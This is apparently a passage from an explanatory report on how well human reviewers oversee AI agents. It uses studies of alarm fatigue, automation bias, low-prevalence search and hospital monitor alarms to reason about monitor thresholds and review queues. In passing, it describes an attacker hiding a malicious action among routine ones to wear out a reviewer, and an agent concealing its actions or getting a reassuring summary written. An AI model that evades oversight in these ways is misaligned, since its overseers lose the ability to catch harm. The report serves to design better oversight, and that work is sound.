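| 1% | 572 | 5 | 58 |
| 0.1% | 106 | 21 | 45 |
| 0.01% | 42 | 29 | 29 |

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best setting for the monitor alone is the one with a 3.6% false-alarm rate. But for a team that samples 50 flags, that setting is nearly the worst in the table. For that team, the strictest setting catches about 17 times as many harmful sessions, even though it looked indefensible for serious harm when the monitor was considered alone. The order reverses if there are enough staff to read every flag.

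Good ranking makes the threshold matter much less. If harmful sessions always came first, each of the top four settings would lead to 40 catches, because each leaves more than 50 harmful sessions in the queue. A developer can use a sensitive monitor if it trusts its ranking, but without that trust, it should set the monitor to flag fewer sessions or hire more reviewers. Before deciding, it should know roughly how many cases those reviewers can read.

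The evidence a reviewer sees matters as well as the time they have. In the model that Sorkin and Woods used, the operator could look at the underlying readings. A reviewer who sees only an AI-written summary of a flag has mostly the same evidence as the AI. They can still catch errors of judgement, but have little chance of noticing a fact that the summary omitted.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

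The tables so far assume that a reviewer recognises 80% of harmful cases, no matter how many cases they have already reviewed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) does not make this assumption. It simulates a different arrangement, in which an AI guard either lets an agent's action run or escalates it to a person for approval.

Turan chose 125 difficult actions and labelled them by hand. Fifty-four were ambiguous, such as installing a software package or deploying code to a test server. Another 23 were disguised or hostile, such as an encoded command to delete files, and 12 looked alarming but were harmless. Turan judged 42 of the 125 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block.

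To see whether others would agree, Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. The majority label matched Turan's own for 74% of the actions. Because the reviewers were AI personas, these results are weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree, but they do show that a guard's detection rate can depend on whose labels define harm.

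For the guard, fixed rules gave the clear-cut actions a risk score, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The guard escalated actions that scored at or above a threshold and allowed the rest. Turan assumed that after ℓ reviews, a person's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

The simulated human reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, it reaches that minimum at the 65th review. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that ran, either because the guard allowed them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

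| Reviewer's capacity | Escalation rate with the least harm | Dangerous actions that run at that rate | Dangerous actions that run if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating every action let more danger through than escalating about two-thirds of them. In the formula, escalating a dangerous action always gives it some chance of being caught, but every escalation beyond the reviewer's capacity makes the next review less reliable. When the extra escalations are mostly harmless, they use up the reviewer's attention and catch almost no additional danger.

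Turan chose the shape, slope and floor of this fatigue curve rather than measuring them, and says the result follows from assuming a reviewer who steadily tires. If the simulated reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be best. Another reason the rates of 64% to 72% are no guide to practice is that 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, needed a person's approval or a block under Turan's labels. In ordinary traffic, where nearly every action is harmless, a guard that escalated two-thirds of actions would overwhelm its reviewers. The useful part of the simulation is the mechanism, which would apply at any base rate if reviewers tire in roughly this way.

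Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many routine ones. A guard that escalated 88% of routine actions wore out a reviewer with a capacity of 25 so quickly that the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that escalated 26% of them delayed the attack but did not prevent it. The success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 routine actions, then rose to about 80% by about 250, as high as it eventually got against the stricter guard.

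The idea of a reviewer who tires comes from earlier research on learning to defer, in which an AI system learns which cases to decide itself and which to leave to a person. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system that accounts for how many cases the person has already handled. Their simulated person's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve and doesn't recover until the next session. On image-classification tasks, the system was more accurate than methods that treat human accuracy as constant. Because the training and the tests used the same kind of invented curve, this result shows that such a system can adapt to fatigue of a known general form, but not that real experts tire that way.

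Turan's other main source, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), describes a system that divides fraud alerts among an AI model and nine simulated analysts. The system assigns different costs to misses and false alarms and limits how many alerts each analyst can take, but it assumes that an analyst's accuracy doesn't change with workload. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. This setup is closer to the problem of staffing a weekly review team, where available hours may matter more than tiredness within a session.

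In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The researchers used accuracy curves from real labellers to simulate an expert. Their system estimates the expert's current reliability from recent right and wrong answers, so it needs no formula for fatigue, but it does need to find out whether the expert was right. In reviews of AI agents, a wrongly dismissed flag may never be discovered, so such a system would have little to learn from unless the developer inserted cases with known answers.

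Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. That decline means more false alarms, whereas Turan's reviewer errs in the opposite direction by approving too much. Estimating how fatigue affects an AI monitoring team therefore requires establishing which kind of error increases.

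### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

A queue also delays review. In the example, 572 flags arrive each week and people read 50, so the backlog grows by 522 a week and reaches 2,088 after four weeks. If reviewers take the oldest flag first, a flag that arrives then will wait about 42 weeks, and the agent will have finished its work before anyone reads it.

Reviewers need spare capacity to avoid long delays, because flags arrive unevenly and some take longer to read than others. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and a single reviewer, the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of flags the reviewer can clear in a week and λ is the average number that arrive. If the reviewer can clear 50 flags a week, the average delay is 0.1 weeks, or less than a day, when 40 arrive. It rises to a full week when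 49 arrive and has no limit when 50 arrive.

As shown earlier, a filter catches the most when it fills all of the reviewers' time, but a team that runs at full capacity in a normal week has no time to spare when a faulty agent produces hundreds of flags in an afternoon. The team can keep the queue short by discarding flags that have waited too long, but it needs to count them as misses. Reviewing the most serious flags first protects the urgent cases if the ranking is good, but makes the others wait longer. The ranking also has to depend on whether the agent is still running, since a moderately worrying flag on an unfinished task may deserve attention before a serious one on a task that ended last week.

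## Laboratory experiments on people who work with imperfect alarms

Most of the calculations so far used a fixed 80% chance that a reviewer would recognise a harmful case. Experiments on how people use alarms suggest that this chance would change with how many false alarms the reviewer had seen, how rare real harm was and what verdict the AI gave on each case. Most participants were students who watched simulated instruments or searched pictures, so the experiments are better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size in a team that reads transcripts.

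### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people tend to respond to later alarms more slowly or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

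Probability matching works badly for someone who can't tell in advance which alarms are true. The example filter sends reviewers 572 flags, 72 of them real. If a team had time for all 572 but opened only 13% of them at random, to match the filter's precision, it would open about 72 flags and find about nine of the harmful sessions. Reviewers who could spot the more suspicious flags at a glance would do better. Applying probability matching to this filter is also an extrapolation, because Bliss and colleagues tested no alarms that were true less than 25% of the time.

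Field data show little sign of the cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers, who work with many false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. The alerts warned that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% of them were false. Facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or late responses to true ones, and no more cases in which aircraft actually came too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

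The controllers were already watching the radar, so the alert was a second source of information, which may explain the result. Someone who reviews AI agents, however, usually learns about a session only when a flag arrives. The comparison between facilities is also weaker evidence than an experiment, since facilities differ in other ways besides their false alerts.

The share of unhelpful alerts is uncertain. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) put it at 62% for the same kind of alert in en-route control, and at 91% for warnings that an aircraft was too low. The estimates were based partly on how often controllers responded, so an alert about a real danger could have counted as a nuisance if controllers ignored it.

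### Compliance and reliance

An alarm can influence people both when it sounds and when it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. In principle, compliance should depend only on the share of alerts that are correct (precision), and reliance only on the share of silent cases that are harmless. False alarms would then weaken compliance, and misses would weaken reliance.

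*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key to report a failure when the gauge left its safe range. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure. One group had no aid, and the other three had an automated voice that announced failures with different kinds of error. The experimenters told students which kind to expect, and the screen showed after each trial whether they had been right.

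| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Seconds to report a failure | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 | 2.61 |

Students with the aid that was prone to false alarms took more than twice as long to report failures as students with no aid, and they were less accurate, even though the aid never missed a failure. Students with the miss-prone aid did about as well on the gauge as they would have without it. They responded to its alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid did, so the misses had not weakened their compliance.

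False alarms also made students rely less on the aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, but they tracked the target worse during silent periods than students with the perfect aid, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms, while students with the miss-prone aid accepted its silence on only 5% of the failures it missed.

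That experiment had only eight students in each group, so the exact sizes of its effects are uncertain. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found a similar asymmetry in an experiment with 60 students (*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*). Each student had two seconds to decide whether a blurred grid of nine digits contained a 3, as half of the grids did. In two of the four blocks, an automated cue first showed red for "threat" or green for "no threat". For some students, the researchers varied how often the red cue was right and kept the green cue right 90% of the time. For other students, they did the reverse.

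They measured trust as a change in the student's criterion c, which is higher when a person is less willing to report a threat:

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

compliance = c(no cue) − c(red cue)

reliance = c(green cue) − c(no cue)

A value of zero means that the cue had no influence. Compliance with the red cue was about the same whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time. But students relied on the green cue only when the red cue was right 95% of the time, not 75%, even though the green cue was equally accurate in both conditions.

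Dixon and colleagues had suggested that false alarms damage trust more widely than misses because people notice them more easily. Wiczorek and colleagues made both errors equally visible and found that false alarms still damaged trust more widely. They suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them stop relying on it when it indicates no threat.

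Other results favour accepting more false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots tracked a target while an alert helped them watch for conflicts with other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less but tracked the target better. The paper concludes that designers have reason to tolerate more false alarms, because systems that miss conflicts have serious drawbacks.

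### Why silence misleads in a filtered queue

When the alarm was silent, participants in these experiments could still check the gauge or the digits, and they soon learned when it had missed something. A reviewer at the end of a triage chain can't check this way because a dropped flag never appears on the screen, so the reviewer relies on the filter without deciding to. Reviewers would rely on the filter less if they found out about its misses, but the only errors they see regularly are false alarms.

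Reviewers' trust in the monitor may therefore change in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, a stricter criterion raised the monitor's precision from 0.9% to 31% but cut the number of harmful sessions flagged from 90 to 46. If reviewers use the accuracy of alerts to judge how far to trust the absence of an alert, as Wiczorek's students appeared to, they will trust the monitor more after the change, even though it misses five times as many harmful sessions. They may then see less reason to check a sample of unflagged sessions.

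Judging an alarm's silence by how often it is correct would help reviewers little. Harm is so rare that a reviewer who relied on the silence exactly as much as its accuracy warranted would trust it almost completely at either setting. The reason to check cases that raised no alarm is the damage caused by the few misses.

### Errors of omission and commission

The experiments described so far concern alarms that people often distrusted, but people can also trust automation too much, which is called automation bias. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

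Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. They tracked a target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could make both kinds of error but the gauges and map were always right.

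Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. On average, the aided students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they didn't believe it was infallible. Students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

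Yet the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others, because it helped with the 88 events that it handled correctly. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how bad each kind of error is. Based on Skitka's averages, the unaided group would have done better overall if missing an unannounced event were more than about three times as bad as any other error. In AI oversight, an undetected act of sabotage could easily be far more than three times as bad as a wasted review.

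A second experiment tested possible remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Working with a partner did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling students they must verify it. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The bias training had no effect on omission errors.

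Having a partner didn't help, which matters for teams that plan to add a second reviewer, although Skitka's co-pilots were also busy with multiplication problems. An independent second reading might work better than two people sharing one screen. The training result suggests that a warning helps people question a verdict in front of them more than it helps them notice something the aid left out. A reviewer of AI agents would make the equivalent of an omission error if they didn't open a transcript because the AI summary didn't mention the harmful step.

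People can also rely on alarms too little. In Wiczorek's experiment, students with the cues discriminated less well than they would have by obeying them. When one cue was right 75% of the time and the other 90%, the cues alone had a d′ of 1.93, but students who saw both the cues and the pictures reached 1.64 in the first aided block and 1.46 in the second. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which people changed their criterion in the direction an aid recommended, but by less than they should have. Workload may explain the difference from Skitka's experiment, where students had to take attention from other tasks to check the aid, while Wiczorek's had only the picture to judge.

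### Whether a poor aid is worse than none

If an aid is wrong often enough, people may do better without it. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon tried to find how reliable an aid must be to help, by comparing people with and without an imperfect aid in 16 studies. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or hurt, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all cases, with or without a real problem, that it gets right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

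Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect in standard deviations, d. Their fitted line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The line crosses zero at 65%, close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in results. Students using the false-alarm-prone aid in Dixon's experiment, which was 60% reliable, performed more than two standard deviations worse than students with no aid. In another study, people performed about three standard deviations better on an artificial search task with a 67% reliable aid than without one.

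Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and the same research group ran both, using very similar tasks. Without them, there would be no crossing point to estimate. The 70% figure is therefore a rough summary of a few experiments, and it may mostly reflect one kind of simulated flying.

It is also nearly useless for AI monitors, because their reliability depends mostly on how they classify harmless sessions. The example monitor is right about 99% of all sessions, yet only one in 112 of its flags is real. Precision, the share of flags that are real, describes the reviewer's experience better, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between precision and the benefit of an aid. Both analyses included only studies in which people could see all the information the aid had used, whereas reviewers working from a filtered queue cannot.

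### Missing what is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, and laboratory searches show that this low-prevalence effect can be large. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in a mock baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contain one. Much of this research follows the work of the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues.

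People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they use a stricter criterion, meaning they need more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change.

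Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 misses 11% of harmful cases and wrongly marks 11% of harmless ones as harmful. If the reviewer raises the criterion until false alarms fall to 1%, misses rise to about 42%. When only 1% of cases are harmful, the stricter criterion reduces total errors from about 11 in every 100 cases to between one and two. Under the earlier formula for β, searchers who raise their criterion when targets are rare are responding sensibly if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but not if a miss is far worse.

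*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which, when targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and decided more quickly that no target was there. A reviewer who expects another false alarm might similarly stop reading a transcript before reaching the harmful step.

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in this effect between novices and professional searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is a sign of publication bias, so the true average may be below 1.8. Few of the studies tested a prevalence below 1%, though the prevalence in an unfiltered queue of AI flags would probably be that low.

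The shift was also larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. During a long run of harmless cases, they are repeatedly told that "nothing there" is correct. Without feedback, the shift is weaker, and in some classification tasks it reverses as people begin to count borderline cases as targets. AI reviewers often get lopsided feedback. If they escalate a harmless case, an investigation will probably show that they were wrong, but if they dismiss a harmful one, they may never learn of the mistake. This could make them more likely to dismiss cases, although the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined did not test this possibility.

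These results support some filtering. The example filter raises the share of harmful cases in the queue from 0.9% to 13%. According to the relationship that Caruso and colleagues fitted, this would reduce the shift in criterion by about 0.6 standard deviations, although this extrapolates slightly beyond their data. Some shift would remain, because 13% is still low compared with the 50% that researchers use as a baseline.

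Most attempts to stop searchers from missing rare targets have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including pairing searchers, forcing them to respond more slowly and adding other targets that appeared more often. Detection of rare targets improved only when they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as would be expected if searchers had become more willing to report a target.

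Later experiments had some success by changing what people expected or valued. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram-reading task in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual bias, and people reported too many cancers. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of the rare ones, but prevalence still influenced searchers more than reward did. An AI developer could try giving reviewers more credit for finding a real case than for clearing the queue, but it would have to accept more false escalations.

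### People who check the work of language models

Reviewing an AI agent involves reading text and judging intent, which is quite different from finding a digit in a blurred picture. Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which people stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, is closer to that work. The decline fits both the cry-wolf effect and the low-prevalence effect, but the overall rates don't show which was responsible.

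Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents weaken the skills people need to oversee them. In the studies they review of how people check language models, people took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often right, but an agent that hides its actions could exploit them.

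Mitchell and colleagues also cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They conclude that oversight "degrades the overseer". Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, and evidence that people take shortcuts doesn't show how many harmful actions they would miss. Still, it is a reason for developers to test whether reviewers catch more harmful actions when they read part of the transcript before the AI summary.

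Explanations and warnings have had mixed results. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research in which explanations often failed to reduce automation bias, and experiments in which people rated both true and false content as less accurate when a label attributed it to AI. In signal detection terms, such a label shifts people's criterion without improving their d′, the measure of how well they tell true content from false. To help reviewers separate good summaries from bad ones, a developer would have to give them evidence about the particular case, such as a link to the command behind each statement.

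Time pressure also seems to make reviewers more likely to approve. Naito describes evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Patent examiners are experts who review long documents, so they resemble AI reviewers more closely than students operating a joystick do.

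### Effects that would oppose each other in AI oversight

If an AI summary describes a flagged session as dangerous, automation bias would push the reviewer to accept the summary, while past false alarms and the rarity of real harm would push the reviewer to dismiss the flag. These pressures might partly cancel out. But if the summary makes a harmful session look routine, all of them would push the reviewer towards dismissal. Such a summary is especially likely when the agent conceals its actions.

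A stricter filter raises precision, which should make reviewers respond to more of the flags and miss fewer of the real ones. But it also gives them fewer chances to see the AI make mistakes, and Skitka's students made fewer commission errors if they thought the aid often gave wrong instructions. A looser filter might keep reviewers sceptical, but they would have to read far more harmless transcripts.

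Feedback on whether each case was harmful would help reviewers learn when to trust the AI, but in a queue with few harmful cases it would also keep reminding them that most flags are false. Bursts of known harmful cases could counter this, but reviewers would then escalate more harmless cases. A developer could find out which effects are strongest by giving reviewers a queue with a few harmful transcripts, randomly varying whether the AI summary is alarming or reassuring, and counting how many of the harmful transcripts they catch.

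## Hospital alarms and how staff respond to them

Hospital studies provide better evidence than student experiments about how trained staff behave when most alarms need no action, because nurses answer alarms as part of their job and a patient can die if they miss one. The hospital studies are harder to interpret, though, because researchers can rarely control how many alarms a nurse hears and they disagree about which alarms to call false.

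### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

In intensive care, sensors connect each patient to a monitor that tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) sorts the monitor's alarms into three groups. A parameter alarm means a measurement has stayed outside its set limits for a few seconds. An arrhythmia alarm means software has detected an abnormal rhythm in the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. A technical alarm reports a fault such as a loose electrode. The most urgent alarms sound until someone silences them. A patient can set one off by brushing their teeth, because the movement disturbs the ECG.

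*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that manufacturers deliberately accept many false alarms. In signal detection terms, they set a low criterion. Hospitals then choose their own default limits, and nurses can adjust some of these for individual patients.

### False alarms and true alarms that need no action

Besides false alarms, monitors raise accurate alarms about things that nobody needs to treat. One patient in Drew's study had a persistently irregular heart rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. The monitor raised 15,296 alarms about the rhythm and 15,433 about the rate. Alarms of all kinds averaged 211 an hour over the patient's six-day stay. Most were probably true, but they gave the staff no new information. Similarly, an AI monitor can raise an accurate alert about an agent deleting files at the user's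 request.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) avoids the words "true" and "false" because studies use them differently. It defines an alarm as valid if the alarm correctly described the patient's condition. A valid alarm was also actionable if it led staff to intervene or consult a colleague at the bedside, or if it should have done so but staff missed or misread it. The two measures gave very different results at the children's hospital in the study.

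| Unit | Alarms about patients' condition | Valid | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 1,014 | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| General ward | 1,431 | 38.9% | 1.0% |

The same intensive-care data could support a claim that 24% of alarms were false or that 87% needed no action. Reviews often fail to separate these two categories. Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, report that 85% to 99% of alarms are "false or clinically insignificant". *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives almost the same range, 86% to 99.5%, but calls all of those alarms false. Studies that count false alarms separately find fewer. Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, cite one study that found 15.3% of alarms were false and another that found 43.6%.

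Even "actionable" has several meanings. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) counts an alarm as actionable only if staff respond with a treatment, not if they just check on the patient. A study of newborns, described below, counted an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse entered the room within 90 seconds. Automatic logs cannot establish whether an alarm was actionable either. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, two-thirds of the low-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them, but the logs did not show whether the baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had helped.

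Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found the studies too different to combine into one average. The share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 36%. It was highest on adult wards, at 20% to 36%, and about 1% on the one children's ward. With the example filter described earlier, 13% of the flags that reach reviewers are real, about the same as the actionable share in Bonafide's intensive care unit.

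### Thirty-one days of alarms

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. Their monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms, most of which appeared only as text on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day.

The researchers then checked whether each of the 12,671 alarms for six serious rhythm problems was true. Four nurses with doctorates and special training examined seven ECG traces for each alarm, along with blood pressure and oxygen readings where available. If the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but blood pressure was still pulsing normally, the alarm was false. Pairs of annotators judged 300 alarms separately and agreed on 95% of them.

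In the study, 88.8% of the alarms were false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one type of slow rhythm. A single patient with weak ECG signals accounted for 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 502 were true. One patient, whose implanted device quickly ended each episode, accounted for 334 of the true alarms. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or longer, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. Those 12 episodes were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

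The annotators could often identify a false alarm only because they saw all seven ECG traces. The bedside screen showed two, which sometimes did not include the one clean trace. The study provides little evidence about events that should have set off an alarm but didn't, because the annotators examined only the occasions when an alarm went off.

### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues recorded 210 hours of video in the rooms of 40 children. They measured how long nurses took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared these response times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

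| Unit and recent non-actionable alarms | Alarms timed | Minutes until half were answered | Minutes until three-quarters were answered | Estimate from statistical model, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
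| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

Nurses responded more slowly after more non-actionable alarms, as the cry-wolf experiments would predict. On the ward, the difference was mostly among the slowest responses. In the group with the most exposure to non-actionable alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, but a quarter went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

The study can't establish that the earlier alarms caused the delay. It included too few nurses and patients to adjust for other differences between them, and the most exposed groups may include only a handful of children. A nurse may also have checked a child repeatedly and correctly concluded that the next alarm could wait. Bonafide and colleagues called their result consistent with alarm fatigue and asked for larger studies.

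A larger study at the same hospital did not confirm the link. The researchers filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit for 551 hours and modeled several influences on response time at once. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of recent non-actionable alarms had no effect on response time. Nurses responded a little more slowly with each hour of their shift, and faster if they had only one patient or less than a year's experience.

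HealthDay reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical, and that nurses answered those in about a minute on average. Half of all alarms took 10.4 minutes or more to answer. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* takes this as a sign that nurses were good at predicting which alarms would be important.

That is probably right, but the measure may make them look better than they are. If the study used the 2015 definition, an alarm could count as actionable because a nurse arrived in time to do something, while one that stopped before anyone came would be more likely to count as non-actionable. Some of the link between an alarm's importance and the speed of the response could therefore come from the definition.

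Earlier research on adults also gives only partial support to the cry-wolf explanation. Paine and colleagues describe a study in which nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients with the most oxygen alarms, compared with 42 to 45 seconds for the others. Exposure to false alarms specifically made no difference to response time. This fits better with nurses being slowed by the number of alarms they had to handle than with nurses no longer trusting them.

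### Responses in a newborn unit

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of a Dutch unit where each baby has a private room. Nurses received critical alarms on handheld devices. A camera in each of ten rooms took a picture every five seconds. The monitors raised 5,967 critical alarms over 2,369 hours.

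When no nurse was already in the room, one entered within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms. The median time for these responses was 55 seconds, which doesn't measure how long the other babies waited.

Nurses were more likely to respond to a slow heartbeat than to low oxygen, and much less likely to respond to a ventilator alarm. They also responded more often to longer alarms. Differences between individual babies explained 30% of the variation in responses. Nurses responded less to babies with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms seldom required action, and more to those with acute problems such as infection or bleeding in the brain.

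Most alarms were over before a nurse could have reached the room. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, and the median slow-heartbeat alarm lasted six. In a survey, most of the unit's nurses considered critical alarms relevant, but only 23% said they went to the room immediately. Nurses usually looked first at the handheld device or at the baby's readings on another screen.

Joshi and colleagues showed that nurses were choosing which alarms to answer, and that their choices made medical sense. They did not test whether earlier alarms slowed later responses, so their study cannot show that fatigue was the reason 74% of alarms got no prompt response.

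### When a slow response is reasonable

A nurse who treated every alarm as an emergency would have much less time for other work. At the rate Drew measured, a nurse with two patients would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, and spending two minutes on each would take more than six hours. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, notes that alarms from different patients can sound at once. Answering one quickly may therefore delay the response to another.

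Slow responses are therefore reasonable when precision is low and the nurse has some other way to recognise an emergency. Nurses know their patients, see their readings and hear how long an alarm lasts. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that only 7% of the nurse responses observed on a children's ward involved a clinical intervention. Response times alone don't show whether a nurse judged that an alarm could wait or had stopped noticing the sound.

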